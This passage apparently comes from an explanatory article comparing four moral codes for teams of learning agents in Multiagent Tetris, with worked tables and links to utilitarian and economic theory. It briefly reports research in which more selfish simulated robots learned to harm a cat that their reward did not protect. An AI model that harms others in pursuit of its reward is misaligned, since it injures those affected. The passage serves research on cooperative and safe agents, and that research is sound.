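# Moral codes for teams of learning agents: global, relative, simple and permissive morality compared

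## The team, the joint goal and the origin of the four codes

A moral code for a team of learning agents is a rule that classifies an agent's possible moves as permissible or impermissible based on how they affect the team's members. Such a rule is useful when the members share a goal but have different preferences about what happens on the way to it. In *Teaching Social Behavior through Human Reinforcement for Ad hoc Teamwork*, Alkoby, Rath and Stone (2018) defined four codes for software agents that play a version of Tetris together. The codes, called global, relative, simple and permissive morality, differ in how much an agent may set back a teammate and for what benefit in return.

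In this field, an agent is a program, or a robot controlled by a program, that perceives a situation, acts on it and perceives the result. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial what it should do. The situation is called the state. In Tetris, the state consists of the blocks lying on the board and the one now falling. The agent chooses an action, such as where to place the falling block, and receives a number called the reward. It aims to collect as much reward as it can over the long run, and it learns a policy, which maps states to actions. Nobody tells it which action was right. Rewards may also come late, since a badly placed block can spoil a row many moves later, so the agent has to estimate an action's long-term value as well as its immediate reward.

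Anything left out of the reward has no weight in the policy. If the reward counts only cleared rows, an agent that harms a teammate while clearing a row learns only that the move was good.

### Teammates who could not plan together

A team is easiest to build when one designer controls every member and trains them together. Ad hoc teamwork is harder because the members meet on the job, with no chance to agree on a strategy beforehand. In *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, Stone, Kaminka and colleagues presented the problem to their field in 2010 with the example of a bicycle accident in a foreign park. Several strangers run to help. Somebody has to call an ambulance and somebody has to check the victim's breathing, but nobody knows who has a phone or first aid training, and some of the helpers share no language. A pick-up soccer game among strangers has the same structure, and so would a rescue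 operation with robots from several countries.

Stone and colleagues call the goals and utilities of the helpers in the accident "perfectly aligned", and the test they proposed for a good ad hoc teammate fits that case. For a given task, an evaluator randomly draws a team that can manage it, replaces one member with each of two candidate agents in turn, and compares the scores over many repetitions. The score measures the whole team's result, such as the number of goals or the time to completion. This is sufficient when interests are aligned, but when they diverge, a candidate that gets its results at the expense of what a teammate cares about would still win the comparison.

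Later descriptions of the problem allowed teammates' goals to differ. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes ad hoc teamwork by three assumptions: the learner has no prior coordination with its teammates, it has no control over them, and all of them have a common objective. Teammates may also have individual objectives, or even quite different rewards, provided these do not conflict with the common task. The survey gives the example of a soccer team whose contracts pay forwards for goals and midfielders for assists. A player may then dribble when a pass looks better for the team, while still trying to win the match.

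Few researchers have used this freedom. According to *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas, 2026), the vast majority of existing work assumes a single reward function for the learner and all its teammates. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) still describes the field as the study of cooperation with unfamiliar partners "under shared rewards". Research has moved in other directions, for instance towards language models. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) extends the setting to agents that must reach agreement with an unknown partner in ordinary language.

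Taylor-Davies and colleagues give their agents different goals and study when an agent should cooperate at all. In one of their two test environments, an agent might want apples while its teammate wants oranges, and some fruit takes two agents to collect. The agent has to work out which of its own goals the teammate shares, cooperate on those, and otherwise pursue what it can get alone. A moral code addresses the case where the agents must keep working on the same task, and it sets out what each may do to the others as they work.

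### A joint goal and separate interests

Alkoby and colleagues give the example of a construction crew whose joint goal is to build a house. Each builder prefers a different floor plan or decoration, and each would rather not do more than a fair share of the work. The joint goal counts equally for every member, so if the house gets built, all of them have succeeded. Their preferences about the design and their own workload are individual. A builder who chooses the floor plan she likes may leave a colleague worse off without delaying the house at all.

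Alkoby and colleagues argue that, up to 2018, research on ad hoc teamwork had counted only the first kind of success. A teammate could take actions that served the team in the long run but broke every rule of decent conduct among its members. Their example is a robot that has to wait in line with people. Whether it should push to the front or wait patiently depends on local queuing habits, which it can't work out from its errand.

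They built Multiagent Tetris to get this structure into a form they could control. In ordinary Tetris, blocks of various shapes fall one at a time onto a board, the player decides where each one lands, and a row disappears once it is full. In the multi-agent version, several agents take turns on one board. In each turn, one agent alone steers a fixed number of blocks from appearance to landing. A cleared row counts for the whole team, whoever completed it. The game ends when the board has no space left for another block.

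The experiments used two playing agents, plus a human teammate who judges moves and places no blocks (for consistency, a program imitating a human trainer took this part). The blocks are red, green or blue, and colour is where the two players part ways. Each has a liking or dislike for certain colours side by side. A strong preference counts double:

| Colours side by side | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
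| red and green | +1 | −2 |
| red and blue | −1 | +2 |
| green and blue | +2 | +1 |
| two of the same colour | 0 | 0 |

Both agents gain when green is next to blue. In each of the other two mixed pairs, one agent gains and the other loses, and agent 2's gain or loss is twice the size of agent 1's.

The construction crew is divided over both taste and who does the work, but the agents in the game are divided only over taste. They take turns of equal length, so the division of labour is fixed in advance and neither agent can leave its share of the blocks to the other.

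The Tetris experiments also fit only loosely with ad hoc teamwork as Mirsky and colleagues define it, where the designer controls only one learner and not its teammates. In the experiments, one trainer advises both players, so the whole team learns from the same source. This makes the experiments a cleaner test of whether a team can learn a code, though they are less suited to testing how a lone newcomer would do among teammates with settled habits.

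### Affinity

The table turns into a measure of how much an agent likes a given board. Alkoby and colleagues call it the agent's affinity. Go through all pairs of adjacent blocks, look up what each pair is worth to the agent, and add up:

affinity = sum, over all colour combinations, of (number of adjacent pairs with that combination × the agent's value for it)

Their own example uses a third, imaginary agent that likes red next to blue (+1), strongly dislikes blue next to green (−2) and is indifferent to every other pair (0). The board has 6 red-blue pairs and 8 blue-green pairs, so the agent's affinity is 6 × 1 + 8 × (−2) = −10.

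The two agents in the experiments value the same fourteen pairs differently. On a board with these pairs and no red-green ones, agent 1 would have an affinity of 6 × (−1) + 8 × 2 = 10, and agent 2 would have an affinity of 6 × 2 + 8 × 1 = 20. Affinity depends on both the agent and the board, so a board is good or bad only for a particular agent.

A move changes affinities by changing which blocks are next to each other. If agent 1 places a red block so that it touches one green block and no other colour, agent 1's affinity rises by 1 and agent 2's falls by 2. This fall is damage, which in the codes means a drop in an agent's affinity caused by a teammate's move. On a plain reading of the definition, clearing a row should also change affinities, because it removes the row's colour pairs and the blocks above land beside new neighbours. A move can therefore advance the joint goal and do damage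 at the same time, even if every block was where a teammate liked it.

Adding the affinities of two agents, or comparing one agent's gain with another's loss, also requires that a point mean the same to both. A designer can stipulate this in a game with invented preferences, but nobody can on a building site.

An agent's "likes" and "dislikes" are just numbers, and they affect play in Multiagent Tetris only through the team's code. In the last version of their paper, Alkoby and colleagues have each agent choose the move it predicts will most help the joint goal, then pass that move through a filter that checks it against the code. The agent never tries to raise its own affinity, whereas members of a real building crew would push for their own floor plans unprompted.

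### From a safety grant to four codes

The work began with a grant for research on AI safety. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, opened its second funding round with the *2018 International AI Safety Grants Competition*, a call for projects of up to three years starting on 1 September 2018. In July 2018 it selected ten projects to share $2 million that Elon Musk had donated, as Conn reported in *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust* (2018). Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin, also first author on the 2010 challenge, was to receive $200,000.

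The project's abstract on the institute's grant page, *Ad hoc Teamwork and Moral Feedback* (2023), already contains the main idea. People and agents form a mixed team, the people give negative feedback when an agent does something morally bad, and the agents develop an "inner-conscience". The abstract calls the method M-TAMER, after TAMER, Knox and Stone's earlier framework in which a human trainer watches an agent and rewards or punishes its moves. Alkoby and colleagues chose Tetris for their experiments because TAMER had done well in that game.

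The first version of the paper came out in September 2018. It kept the name M-TAMER and defined each of the four codes as a kind of "morality". A second version in November renamed the method STAR, for "Socially Training Agents via Reinforcement", and called the four codes "social codes". The last version keeps only the global and the simple code. A footnote explains that both are common in many real societies, and that other codes are possible and agents could learn them in the same way. In May 2019, the three researchers presented an extended abstract of *Teaching Social Behavior through Human Reinforcement for Ad hoc Teamwork* at AAMAS, the main conference on multi-agent systems. In it they describe the training method and thank the Future of Life Institute, but they leave out Tetris and don't name any of the codes.

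A passage near the end of the last version may explain why Alkoby and colleagues replaced "morality" with the more modest word. They call human morality their ultimate goal but concede that a yes-or-no verdict on each move is too crude for it, since killing someone is worse than stealing a dollar. Such verdicts are less of a problem for a team's internal rules.

In one line each, the four codes are these:

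- *Global morality*: a move is impermissible only if it lowers the sum of all members' affinities.
- *Relative morality*: a move may damage a teammate only if the damage is smaller than the mover's own gain, or smaller than the mover's own loss.
- *Simple morality*: any move that damages any teammate is impermissible.
- *Permissive morality*: every move is permissible.

All four codes share some assumptions. The last version treats a code as a function that returns 1 for a permissible move and 0 for an impermissible one, with at least one permissible move in every state. The people on a team agree on their code, which need not hold for any other team. The agent only has to learn the code and does not judge whether it is good. Alkoby and colleagues also exclude actions that can do real harm, which they write should be banned outright, for example by law.

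The researchers distinguish their approach from research on safe reinforcement learning, which they say treats an action as safe if it does not lead to an undesired state. They note that most people would like to have a million dollars, but stealing the money is still unacceptable. This example fits the training method better than the four codes. A human trainer can object to the theft itself, whereas the codes only compare affinities before and after a move. Under global, relative and simple morality, the theft can therefore count as wrong only because of the victim's loss, and all four codes would allow a broken promise that took no points from anyone.

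## Four codes applied to the same moves

When two agents play, each of the four codes can judge a move from two numbers. Let x be the change in the mover's affinity and y the change in its teammate's, each measured from the board just before the move to the board just after it. A negative y is damage. The definitions then turn into these tests:

| Code | A move is permissible if |
|---|---|
| Global | x + y is at least 0 |
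| Relative | y is at least 0, or the damage is smaller than the size of x |
| Simple | y is at least 0 |
| Permissive | (no condition) |

The size of x ignores its sign, so a mover that gains 3 points may take 2 from its teammate, and so may a mover that loses 3. Damage of exactly 3 fails in both cases, because the damage has to be smaller than the size of x. Global morality, by contrast, allows a move that leaves the sum unchanged. Alkoby and colleagues mention only moves that raise the sum when they explain the rule, but their definition also allows moves that leave it unchanged.

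### One new pair on the board

The simplest informative move brings exactly one new pair of colours into contact. With the preferences of the two players in the Tetris experiments, there are six cases:

| Move | x (mover) | y (teammate) | Global | Relative | Simple | Permissive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 adds red-green | +1 | −2 | forbids | forbids | forbids | permits |
| Agent 2 adds red-green | −2 | +1 | forbids | permits | permits | permits |
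| Agent 1 adds red-blue | −1 | +2 | permits | permits | permits | permits |
| Agent 2 adds red-blue | +2 | −1 | permits | permits | forbids | permits |
| Agent 1 adds green-blue | +2 | +1 | permits | permits | permits | permits |
| Agent 2 adds green-blue | +1 | +2 | permits | permits | permits | permits |

Agent 1's red-green pair fails every test because the total falls by 1, the teammate is worse off, and the damage of 2 exceeds the gain of 1. If agent 2 creates the same pair, the board ends up the same and the total again falls by 1, so global morality still forbids it. But the loss is now agent 2's own, and neither simple nor relative morality limits what an agent may do to itself.

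Swapping x and y doesn't change their sum, so the verdict under global morality is the same whoever moves. A trainer could apply it by comparing two pictures of the board. To apply simple or relative morality, the trainer also has to know whose turn it was.

Most blocks touch more than one neighbour, and the effects of each pair add up. If agent 1 lays a green block against one red block and one blue block, it gains 1 + 2 = 3 points, while agent 2 loses 2 and gains 1, for damage of 1. Global and relative morality permit the move, but simple morality forbids it. With a second blue neighbour, agent 2's change rises to 0 and simple morality permits the move too, so two green-blue pairs offset one red-green pair when agent 1 moves under that code.

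Global morality needs far less compensation. A green-blue pair raises the total by 3 and a red-green pair lowers it by only 1, so one green-blue pair offsets three red-green ones. If agent 1's green block touches three red blocks and one blue one, agent 1 gains 5 points and agent 2 loses 5. Global morality permits this move because the changes sum to 0, but relative morality forbids it because the damage is not smaller than the gain.

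### When clearing a row does damage

The order of events within a move matters because clearing a row also removes its colour pairs. In the rules used for the proofs in *Tetris is Hard, Even to Approximate* (Demaine, Hohenberger and Liben-Nowell, 2008), the landed piece fills its squares before any full row disappears, and one piece can clear several rows at once.

A single move can therefore create pairs around the landed piece, destroy pairs inside the cleared row and along its two edges, and create new vertical pairs where the rows above and below meet. If every two touching squares count as a pair, a row that lacks only its last square on a standard board ten squares wide holds eight side-by-side pairs and forms up to nine more with the row above and nine with the row below. Filling the gap clears the row and destroys up to 26 existing pairs.

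Suppose the net effect of clearing the row is the loss of one green-blue pair, the only mixed pair both players like. Whichever agent clears it, the team scores the row, agent 1 loses 2 points and agent 2 loses 1. If agent 1 makes the move, global and simple morality forbid it, but relative morality permits it because the damage of 1 to agent 2 is smaller than agent 1's own loss of 2. If agent 2 makes the move, only permissive morality permits it.

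These verdicts are a derivation from the definitions, and Alkoby and colleagues do not discuss the case.

Some clearances don't hurt a teammate. Removing a red-green pair has the same effect on both players as adding a red-blue one, so agent 1 may do it under any code, and agent 2 may do it under any code except simple morality. Under global morality, the better a row suits the players' joint taste, the harder it is to clear permissibly, because each move must leave the total at least as high as before. A team that never breaks the code can clear a row full of green-blue pairs only if the same move makes up the loss elsewhere on the board.

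Clearances are also the only moves in this game that can hurt both players at once. Suppose a move clears no row. Let c be the number of new green-blue pairs and d the number of new red-green pairs minus the number of new red-blue pairs. By the preference table, agent 1's affinity changes by d + 2c and agent 2's by c − 2d. Since the move destroys no pairs, c cannot be negative. Agent 1 can then lose only if d is below 0, and agent 2 only if d is above 0, so they can't both lose. Relative morality's allowance for damage smaller than the mover's own loss can therefore apply only to moves that clear a row in Multiagent Tetris.

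### The plane of gains and losses

One graph can show all of these verdicts, with x on the horizontal axis, y on the vertical axis and each move drawn as an arrow from the centre. An arrow points right if the move benefits the mover and up if it benefits the teammate.

Every code's verdict on a move depends only on the direction of the arrow, so doubling both x and y doesn't change it. *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* (2020) relies on the same property. It describes how a group shares out its reward by a "reward angle" between one player's reward and everyone else's, which stays the same however large the rewards are. Each player has a target angle, and its reward varies gradually with the distance from that target, whereas the moral codes draw sharp lines between directions.

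Simple morality forbids everything below the horizontal axis, which is half of all directions. Global morality also forbids half, but its boundary is the diagonal from upper left to lower right, where one player's gain equals the other's loss. Relative morality forbids a quarter of directions, a wedge extending 45 degrees to either side of straight down. Permissive morality forbids nothing. Moves in a real game may not be spread evenly across directions, so the measured shares of impermissible moves can be quite different.

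Evolutionary biologists divide the same plane by the signs of the two effects. *War and peace*, a review of social interactions in infections, distinguishes mutual benefit, selfishness, altruism and spite, and *Resolving selfish and spiteful interdependent conflict* sorts actions in the same way by their effects on an instigator and a recipient. The biological review measures effects in lifetime reproductive success, but the labels carry over to affinity points as long as nobody reads a motive into them:

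| Effect on mover and teammate | Global permits | Relative permits | Simple permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual benefit (both gain) | all | all | all |
| Altruism (mover loses, teammate gains) | if the teammate gains at least as much as the mover loses | all | all |
| Selfishness (mover gains, teammate loses) | if the mover gains at least as much as the teammate loses | if the mover gains more than the teammate loses | none |
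| Spite (both lose) | none | if the mover loses more than the teammate | none |

Global and simple morality prohibit some of the same moves, but each also prohibits moves that the other allows. Only global morality prohibits the altruistic move in agent 2's red-green pair, where the agent loses 2 so that others gain 1. In agent 2's red-blue pair, the move is selfish but the agent gains more than others lose, and only simple morality prohibits it.

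Relative morality permits everything that simple morality permits, and everything that global morality permits except when the damage equals the mover's gain. It allows damage smaller than the mover's gain and damage smaller than the mover's loss. The allowance for gains would produce both results on its own. The allowance for losses adds another eighth of the plane, which contains the spiteful moves that harm the teammate but harm the mover more. Global and simple morality both forbid all of these spiteful moves.

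### Boards with no permissible move

Alkoby and colleagues assume that every state has at least one permissible move, but the tests don't guarantee it. Suppose the whole upper surface of the pile is green and agent 1 has to place a red block. Wherever the block lands, it touches only green, and every contact gives agent 1 one point and takes two from agent 2. Unless the block clears a row, global, relative and simple morality forbid every placement, and agent 1 has to break the code to keep playing. If the red block falls in agent 2's turn, global morality still forbids every placement, while simple and relative morality permit any placement because agent 2 alone bears the loss.

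A rule that ranks the available moves against each other avoids this problem. In *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (2022), for example, a robot's plan is permissible by the utilitarian principle only if it leads to one of the best states the robot could reach. As long as the robot can rank those states, at least one plan passes, however bad the options are.

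When the options are good, global morality is instead the more permissive of the two rules. If agent 2 can place a blue block beside a green one, raising the total by 3, or beside a red one, raising it by 1, global morality permits both. A utilitarian test that ranked boards by total affinity would permit only the green-blue placement. Global morality only sets a minimum for the team's total, so a team can satisfy it for a whole game without ever choosing the move its members would jointly like best.

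### A third player

Alkoby and colleagues note that Multiagent Tetris could include more than two players, but they define relative morality using the mover's "teammate", in the singular. With a third player, two of the results above need revising.

Suppose a move leaves the mover's affinity unchanged, gives teammate A 5 points and takes 1 from teammate B. Global morality permits the move because the total rises by 4. Relative morality forbids it because B's loss of 1 is not smaller than the mover's change of 0. So in a team of three, relative morality no longer permits every move that global morality permits, even setting ties aside. It still permits every move that simple morality permits, since those moves damage nobody.

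Suppose the mover gains 3 points while A and B lose 2 each. Global morality forbids the move because the total falls by 1. Whether relative morality permits it depends on how one counts the losses. The move passes if each loss of 2 is compared separately with the gain of 3, but fails if the losses are added together to make 4. The definition doesn't specify which method to use, and the choice matters more as the team grows. If the mover gains 3 and ten teammates lose 2 each, the team is 17 points worse off, but a code that compares the losses one by one still permits the move.

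Work on related problems has settled the question in several ways. *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) defines the reward of "the others" as the average reward of every agent except the one in question. A relative code built on that average would permit both of the moves above. When only B loses, the average change for A and B is +2 because A's gain outweighs B's loss. When both lose, the average change is −2, a smaller loss than the mover's gain of 3.

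*Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) gives an agent extra reward based on how well others can expect to do in the state it leaves behind. One version sums the others' prospects, with a separate "caring coefficient" for each of them. Another counts only the prospects of whoever is worst off. This resembles checking teammates one by one and judging the move by the largest loss, but the two rules may pick out different agents, because the teammate that loses the most from a move can still be better off than the rest.

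### Effects that come later

In the experiments, x and y include only the immediate effect of a move. The codes could in principle also count its effects over the next k turns. But a human trainer has to give the verdicts, and while a person can count the pairs a block has just created, they can't work out by hand how it will affect everyone's affinity several turns later.

The reason is the size of the game. *The Game of Tetris in Machine Learning* (Algorta and Şimşek, 2019) reports that a falling piece has a median of 17 possible placements. Even if the trainer knew the next three pieces, they could land in roughly 17 × 17 × 17 = 4,913 ways. If the trainer didn't know them, each could be any of 21 pieces (seven shapes in three colours), and the number of continuations would grow to about 45 million. The paper also gives an estimate of 7 × 2^200 states for ordinary Tetris, in which a square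 is either full or empty. Adding colours multiplies that number further.

Alkoby and colleagues assume that a trainer who approves of a move as effective has its long-term value in mind, so their agents do not need to trace late rewards back to earlier moves. The trainer therefore judges effectiveness by a rough sense of where the game is going, but permissibility by an exact count of the present board.

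Because the codes count only immediate effects, they allow an agent to set up later harm. Suppose the surface of the pile is green except for one gap, and agent 1 fills the gap with a green block that touches only green. Neither affinity changes, so every code permits the move. If agent 2 then receives a red block, it has to place the block on green, losing 2 points for every contact while agent 1 gains 1. All four codes attribute the loss only to agent 2's move.

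The short horizon can also lead to blame when no harm has occurred over a longer period. Suppose agent 1 creates a green-blue pair, which every code permits, and both players gain. Some turns later, agent 2 clears the row and the pair disappears. As far as that pair goes, both players are back where they started. Yet global, relative and simple morality all forbid agent 2's move, because each compares the result with the board just before that move.

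Relative morality can also permit two moves but forbid their combined effect. This cannot happen under global morality, or under simple morality when the same agent makes both moves. For example, agent 1 might place a green block against one red and one blue block. Agent 1 gains 3 points and agent 2 loses 1, which relative morality permits. With its next block, agent 1 clears a row, and the net effect is to remove the green-blue pair. Agent 1 loses 2 points and agent 2 loses 1, which relative morality also permits. Together, the two moves leave agent 1 up 1 point and agent 2 down 2. Adding a single red-green pair would have the same effect, and relative morality forbids it. Since a turn in Multiagent Tetris may consist of several blocks, the verdict can depend on whether the trainer judges each block or the whole turn.

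Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues avoid the trainer's problem by giving the agent estimates of the future. Their agent finishes its task before the others begin, and its final reward depends on the return the others can then expect. One version deducts from that reward only if the others' expected return is lower than it was at the start, so the agent earns nothing for making them better off. This is close to simple morality, with a comparison that reaches further back in time. But the agent can accept the deduction if it gains enough reward of its own, whereas simple morality would rule out the move. Somebody also has to supply a set of estimates of how valuable each state is to the others, with a probability for each estimate, before the agent can learn from them.

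## Global morality: judging a move by the team's total

A move fails Alkoby and colleagues' test for global morality only if it lowers the sum of the team's affinities. A move that leaves the sum unchanged passes, as does one that raises it by 10 points, even though they write in the first version of their paper that global morality "focuses on maximizing social welfare".

An agent picks its most effective move first and uses affinities only to check that move. If the move fails the check, the agent tries the next most effective one until one passes. It may therefore choose a move that leaves the team's total unchanged when a slightly less effective one would have raised it by 3 points.

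In another respect the code is stricter than maximising. An agent that maximised the total would accept a move that lowers it by 1 if that allowed a move on the next turn that raises it by 10. Global morality forbids the first move because each move has to pass separately. Every affinity is 0 on an empty board, so a team that never breaks the code keeps its total at 0 or above for the whole game, although a single member can still fall far below 0.

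Researchers in reinforcement learning more often use the sum as an objective. They give each agent the sum of everyone's rewards as its own reward, and the agent learns whatever policy makes that sum largest over the long run. The two uses can lead to opposite verdicts:

| Situation | Sum as a floor (global morality) | Sum as an objective |
|---|---|---|
| The move changes nobody's affinity | permitted | wrong if another move leads to a higher total |
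| The move costs the mover 1 and gives its teammate 2 | permitted | required, unless another move leads to a higher total |
| The move lowers the total now and raises it by more later | forbidden | better than leaving the total unchanged |
| Every available move lowers the total | all forbidden | the move that leads to the highest total is right |

### Utilitarianism and the compensation test

Classical utilitarianism, the moral theory of Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick, judges an act by the total well-being it produces and counts everyone's well-being equally. Global morality also adds gains and losses across individuals without regard to who receives them. Unlike global morality, standard utilitarianism holds that only the best available act is right, and it counts consequences however late they arrive. Some philosophers defend a weaker "satisficing" version, in which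 an act is right if its outcome is good enough. Global morality is close to that version, with "good enough" set at the team's present total.

Economists have a similar test for policies that help some people and hurt others. Under the Kaldor-Hicks criterion, which Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939, a change is an improvement if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still come out ahead. If repealing a tariff is worth £10 million to consumers and costs farmers £6 million, the repeal meets the criterion even if the farmers receive no compensation.

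Global morality also leaves compensation hypothetical, and in Multiagent Tetris it can even forbid it. If agent 2 creates a red-blue pair, it gains 2 points and agent 1 loses one. The total rises by 1, so the code permits the move. Agent 2 could later create a red-green pair, which gives agent 1 one point and takes two from agent 2, returning both to where they started. But this second move lowers the total by 1, so the code forbids it unless it also creates something else valuable, such as a green-blue pair. Money can pass from winner to loser without loss, at least in the simple version of the economists' test, whereas agents can transfer affinity points only through moves, and the colours determine how much each agent gains or loses.

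### When the same member always pays

The best-known objection to adding up gains and losses is that one member may have to bear the losses while others gain. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (Xu, Braud and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a strict utilitarian, who might conclude that a healthy person should donate a kidney to a stranger because the saved life outweighs the donor's loss.

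If the team's total is an objective, the healthy person must donate the kidney. If it is only a floor, the healthy person may keep the kidney, because doing nothing leaves the total unchanged. But the floor would also permit a third person to take the kidney without asking, since the total would still rise. Likewise, when the stakes are small, no member has to sacrifice anything for the others, but the others may sacrifice that member's interests.

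In Multiagent Tetris, agent 1 is the member exposed to losses. It loses 1 point for each red-blue pair, while agent 2 gains 2, and global morality sets no limit on how many of these pairs agent 2 may create. After twenty of them, agent 1 is at −20 and agent 2 is at +40. Without a moral code, if the players created red-green and red-blue pairs equally often, the gains and losses from those pairs would cancel out for both agents. Of these two pairs, global morality allows only red-blue on its own, which favors agent 2. Agent 1 can catch up through green-blue pairs, which give it 2 points and agent 2 1 point, but it takes three of them for every red-blue pair to make the two affinities equal.

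John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that the problem arises because utilitarianism treats a whole society like one person, who can sensibly accept a present loss for a later gain. Someone who endures a painful treatment also enjoys the recovery, but Agent 1 never receives any of the 40 points.

Utilitarians often reply that sacrifices like this seldom raise the total in real life. An extra pound is usually worth less to a rich person than to a poor one, so repeatedly taking from the same person does more damage each time. Resentment and fear also count as losses, as does the breakdown in cooperation they cause. These considerations don't protect agent 1, because it loses exactly 1 point from a red-blue pair whether its affinity is +50 or −50, the agents feel no resentment, and the code ignores later effects.

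Another utilitarian reply, that sparing one member a loss can deny another a larger gain, does apply to the game. Protecting agent 1 from a red-blue pair saves it 1 point but denies agent 2 a gain of 2 points, and a defender of the sum can ask why agent 1's point should matter more than agent 2's two. This reply holds only if a point is worth the same to both agents.

### Comparing one agent's points with another's

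A small change to the preference table shows how much depends on that assumption. Suppose the designer multiplies all of agent 1's values by the same number. Agent 1 still ranks every board in the same order as before, but the verdicts on the two disputed pairs change:

| Agent 1's scale | Red-green pair | Red-blue pair |
|---|---|---|
| as in the experiments | +1 − 2 = −1, forbidden | −1 + 2 = +1, permitted |
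| doubled | +2 − 2 = 0, permitted | −2 + 2 = 0, permitted |
| tripled | +3 − 2 = +1, permitted | −3 + 2 = −1, forbidden |

With the original numbers, agent 2 is allowed to create the pair it likes, but agent 1 isn't. Tripling agent 1's scale reverses this, although neither agent's preferences have changed. Rescaling doesn't affect simple morality, because it uses only the signs of the changes, and multiplying by a positive number preserves them.

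However, global morality does not require the agents' affinity scales to share a zero point. If the designer adds 100 points to agent 1's affinity for every board, all verdicts stay the same, because the 100 is counted both before and after each move and cancels out. The verdicts depend on how much a change matters to one agent compared with another, but not on which agent is better off overall.

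Philosophers and economists call this the problem of interpersonal comparison. In the 1930s Lionel Robbins argued that no observation could show that one person's satisfaction was greater than another's, and the Kaldor-Hicks criterion was partly an attempt to get around his argument by comparing sums of money. That introduces a bias, since a rich person may pay more than a poor person for something the rich person cares about less. If a team asked its members to report their preferences, each could gain by exaggerating, and agent 1 would only need to triple the values it reported.

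### Learning what a teammate gains

To apply global morality, an agent also has to know how its moves affect others. In the Tetris experiments, the agents get this knowledge from the trainer's verdicts. Without a trainer, they need another source.

Most methods that make learning agents consider each other's interests give every agent access to the others' rewards. This is easy in a simulation because the rewards are numbers in the same program. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) point out in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* that it is often unrealistic outside a simulation. For example, competing manufacturers of self-driving cars have no reason to share their cars' objectives with each other.

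An agent can instead estimate another agent's reward by putting itself in that agent's place. Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, built an early version of this idea around the golden rule. Their agent learns two estimates. The first is the reward it can expect for itself after each action. For the second, the program simulates the agent and its neighbour swapping places, and uses the first estimate to value the neighbour's position as if it were the agent's own. The agent then acts on a weighted average of the two. A "selfishness" weight of 1 makes it an ordinary selfish learner, and a weight of 0 makes it pursue only its estimate of the neighbour's reward. Bussmann and colleagues describe the method as maximising an estimate of both agents' combined rewards, "which embodies a utilitarian ethic".

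The test used a simulated robot that shares a small grid with a cat. The robot earns 1 point for every step it stays in operation, up to 500 steps. When they collide, whichever of the two was above or to the right harms the other. If the cat harms the robot, the episode ends, and if the robot harms the cat, the cat disappears. Since the cat is the only danger, harming it helps the robot survive, and the robot's reward doesn't penalize it for doing so. The more selfish robots harmed the cat more often. The less selfish ones took longer to learn to survive, but eventually did so without harming the cat.

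The programmers had to write the swap by hand, and it used the cat's position even when the robot could not see the cat. Mohamed and colleagues remove the hand-written swap and let all the agents learn at the same time. During training each agent receives a record of what every other agent saw and did, but not of the rewards the others earned. It uses the record in four steps:

1. The agent trains a model on its own experience to predict its reward from what it saw, what it did and what it saw next.
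2. It applies the model to a teammate's step, which gives the reward the agent would have earned in the teammate's place.
3. It keeps a running total of these estimates for each teammate, in which recent steps count more.
4. It feeds the totals into a social preference, a term that makes its own learning depend on how the others are doing.

An agent that only does unrewarded work could forget how to recognize a reward, so each agent also keeps retraining on stored examples of its own rewarded steps.

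One of the social preferences they tested comes close to the sum: the agent counts a weighted average of the others' outcomes in addition to its own. Mohamed and colleagues tried the estimates in two places. They either added them to the agent's reward or used them in the policy update, where they change how strongly the agent reinforces each of its actions. One of the test games was Clean Up, in which agents earn a point for each apple they eat. Apples grow only while the river is clean, and cleaning it earns nothing. With five agents and averages over eight training runs, they obtained these results:

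| What each agent learns from | Apples eaten by the team | Apples eaten by the poorest agent |
|---|---|---|
| its own reward only | 248 | 5 |
| others' true rewards, added to its own | 1,530 | 0 |
| estimated rewards, added to its own | 1,512 | 0 |
| estimated rewards, in the policy update | 1,286 | 83 |

Agents that had to guess each other's rewards therefore produced nearly as much as agents that knew them. In a version where each agent saw only the 15 × 15 squares around it, the policy-update learners still collected about 1,280 apples. The method did less well in Commons Harvest, a game in which apples grow back only if agents leave some uneaten. The policy-update learners collected 416 apples there, while agents that knew the true rewards collected 657. Agents in that game can hit each other with a beam, and the target loses 50 points. Mohamed and colleagues report that this large penalty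 dominated what the reward model learned.

In all of these tests an apple was worth the same to everyone, so projection was correct as long as the model was accurate. Mohamed and colleagues then made apples worth 2 points to two of the five agents in Clean Up, but each agent still judged the others' rewards by what an apple was worth to itself. With the same near-sum preference, the poorest agent's return was 101 under the policy-update method and 1 when agents used the true rewards, while the team's total was similar.

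The result is limited evidence that projection is harmless. A team that wanted the highest total would send the two agents with the double value to eat and leave the cleaning to the rest. No group did this reliably, not even those whose agents knew the true rewards. The two agents ate about as many apples as the others and so ended with about twice the return. Projection did no harm in this test because the agents who had the correct numbers hardly acted on them. Mohamed and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell from this test whether projection would mislead an agent that did act on such numbers.

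In Multiagent Tetris the players differ more seriously, because they disagree about which pairs are good. If agent 1 assumed that its teammate shared its tastes, it would value a red-green pair at +1 for each of them and permit it, although the true total is −1. It would value a red-blue pair at −1 for each and forbid it, although the true total is +1. Agent 2 would judge both pairs correctly, but only because its own preference is the stronger one. With two agents, an estimate that assumes identical tastes always has the same sign as the mover's own gain or loss, so global morality would permit any move that doesn't hurt the mover.

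### What training on the sum does

The case for a summed reward is easiest to see in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two agents each get 4 points if both cooperate and 2 if neither does. If only one cooperates, it gets 1 point and the other gets 5. A selfish agent does better by defecting whatever the other does. If both agents receive the total instead, each does better by cooperating, getting 8 rather than 6 if the other cooperates and 6 rather than 4 if the other defects.

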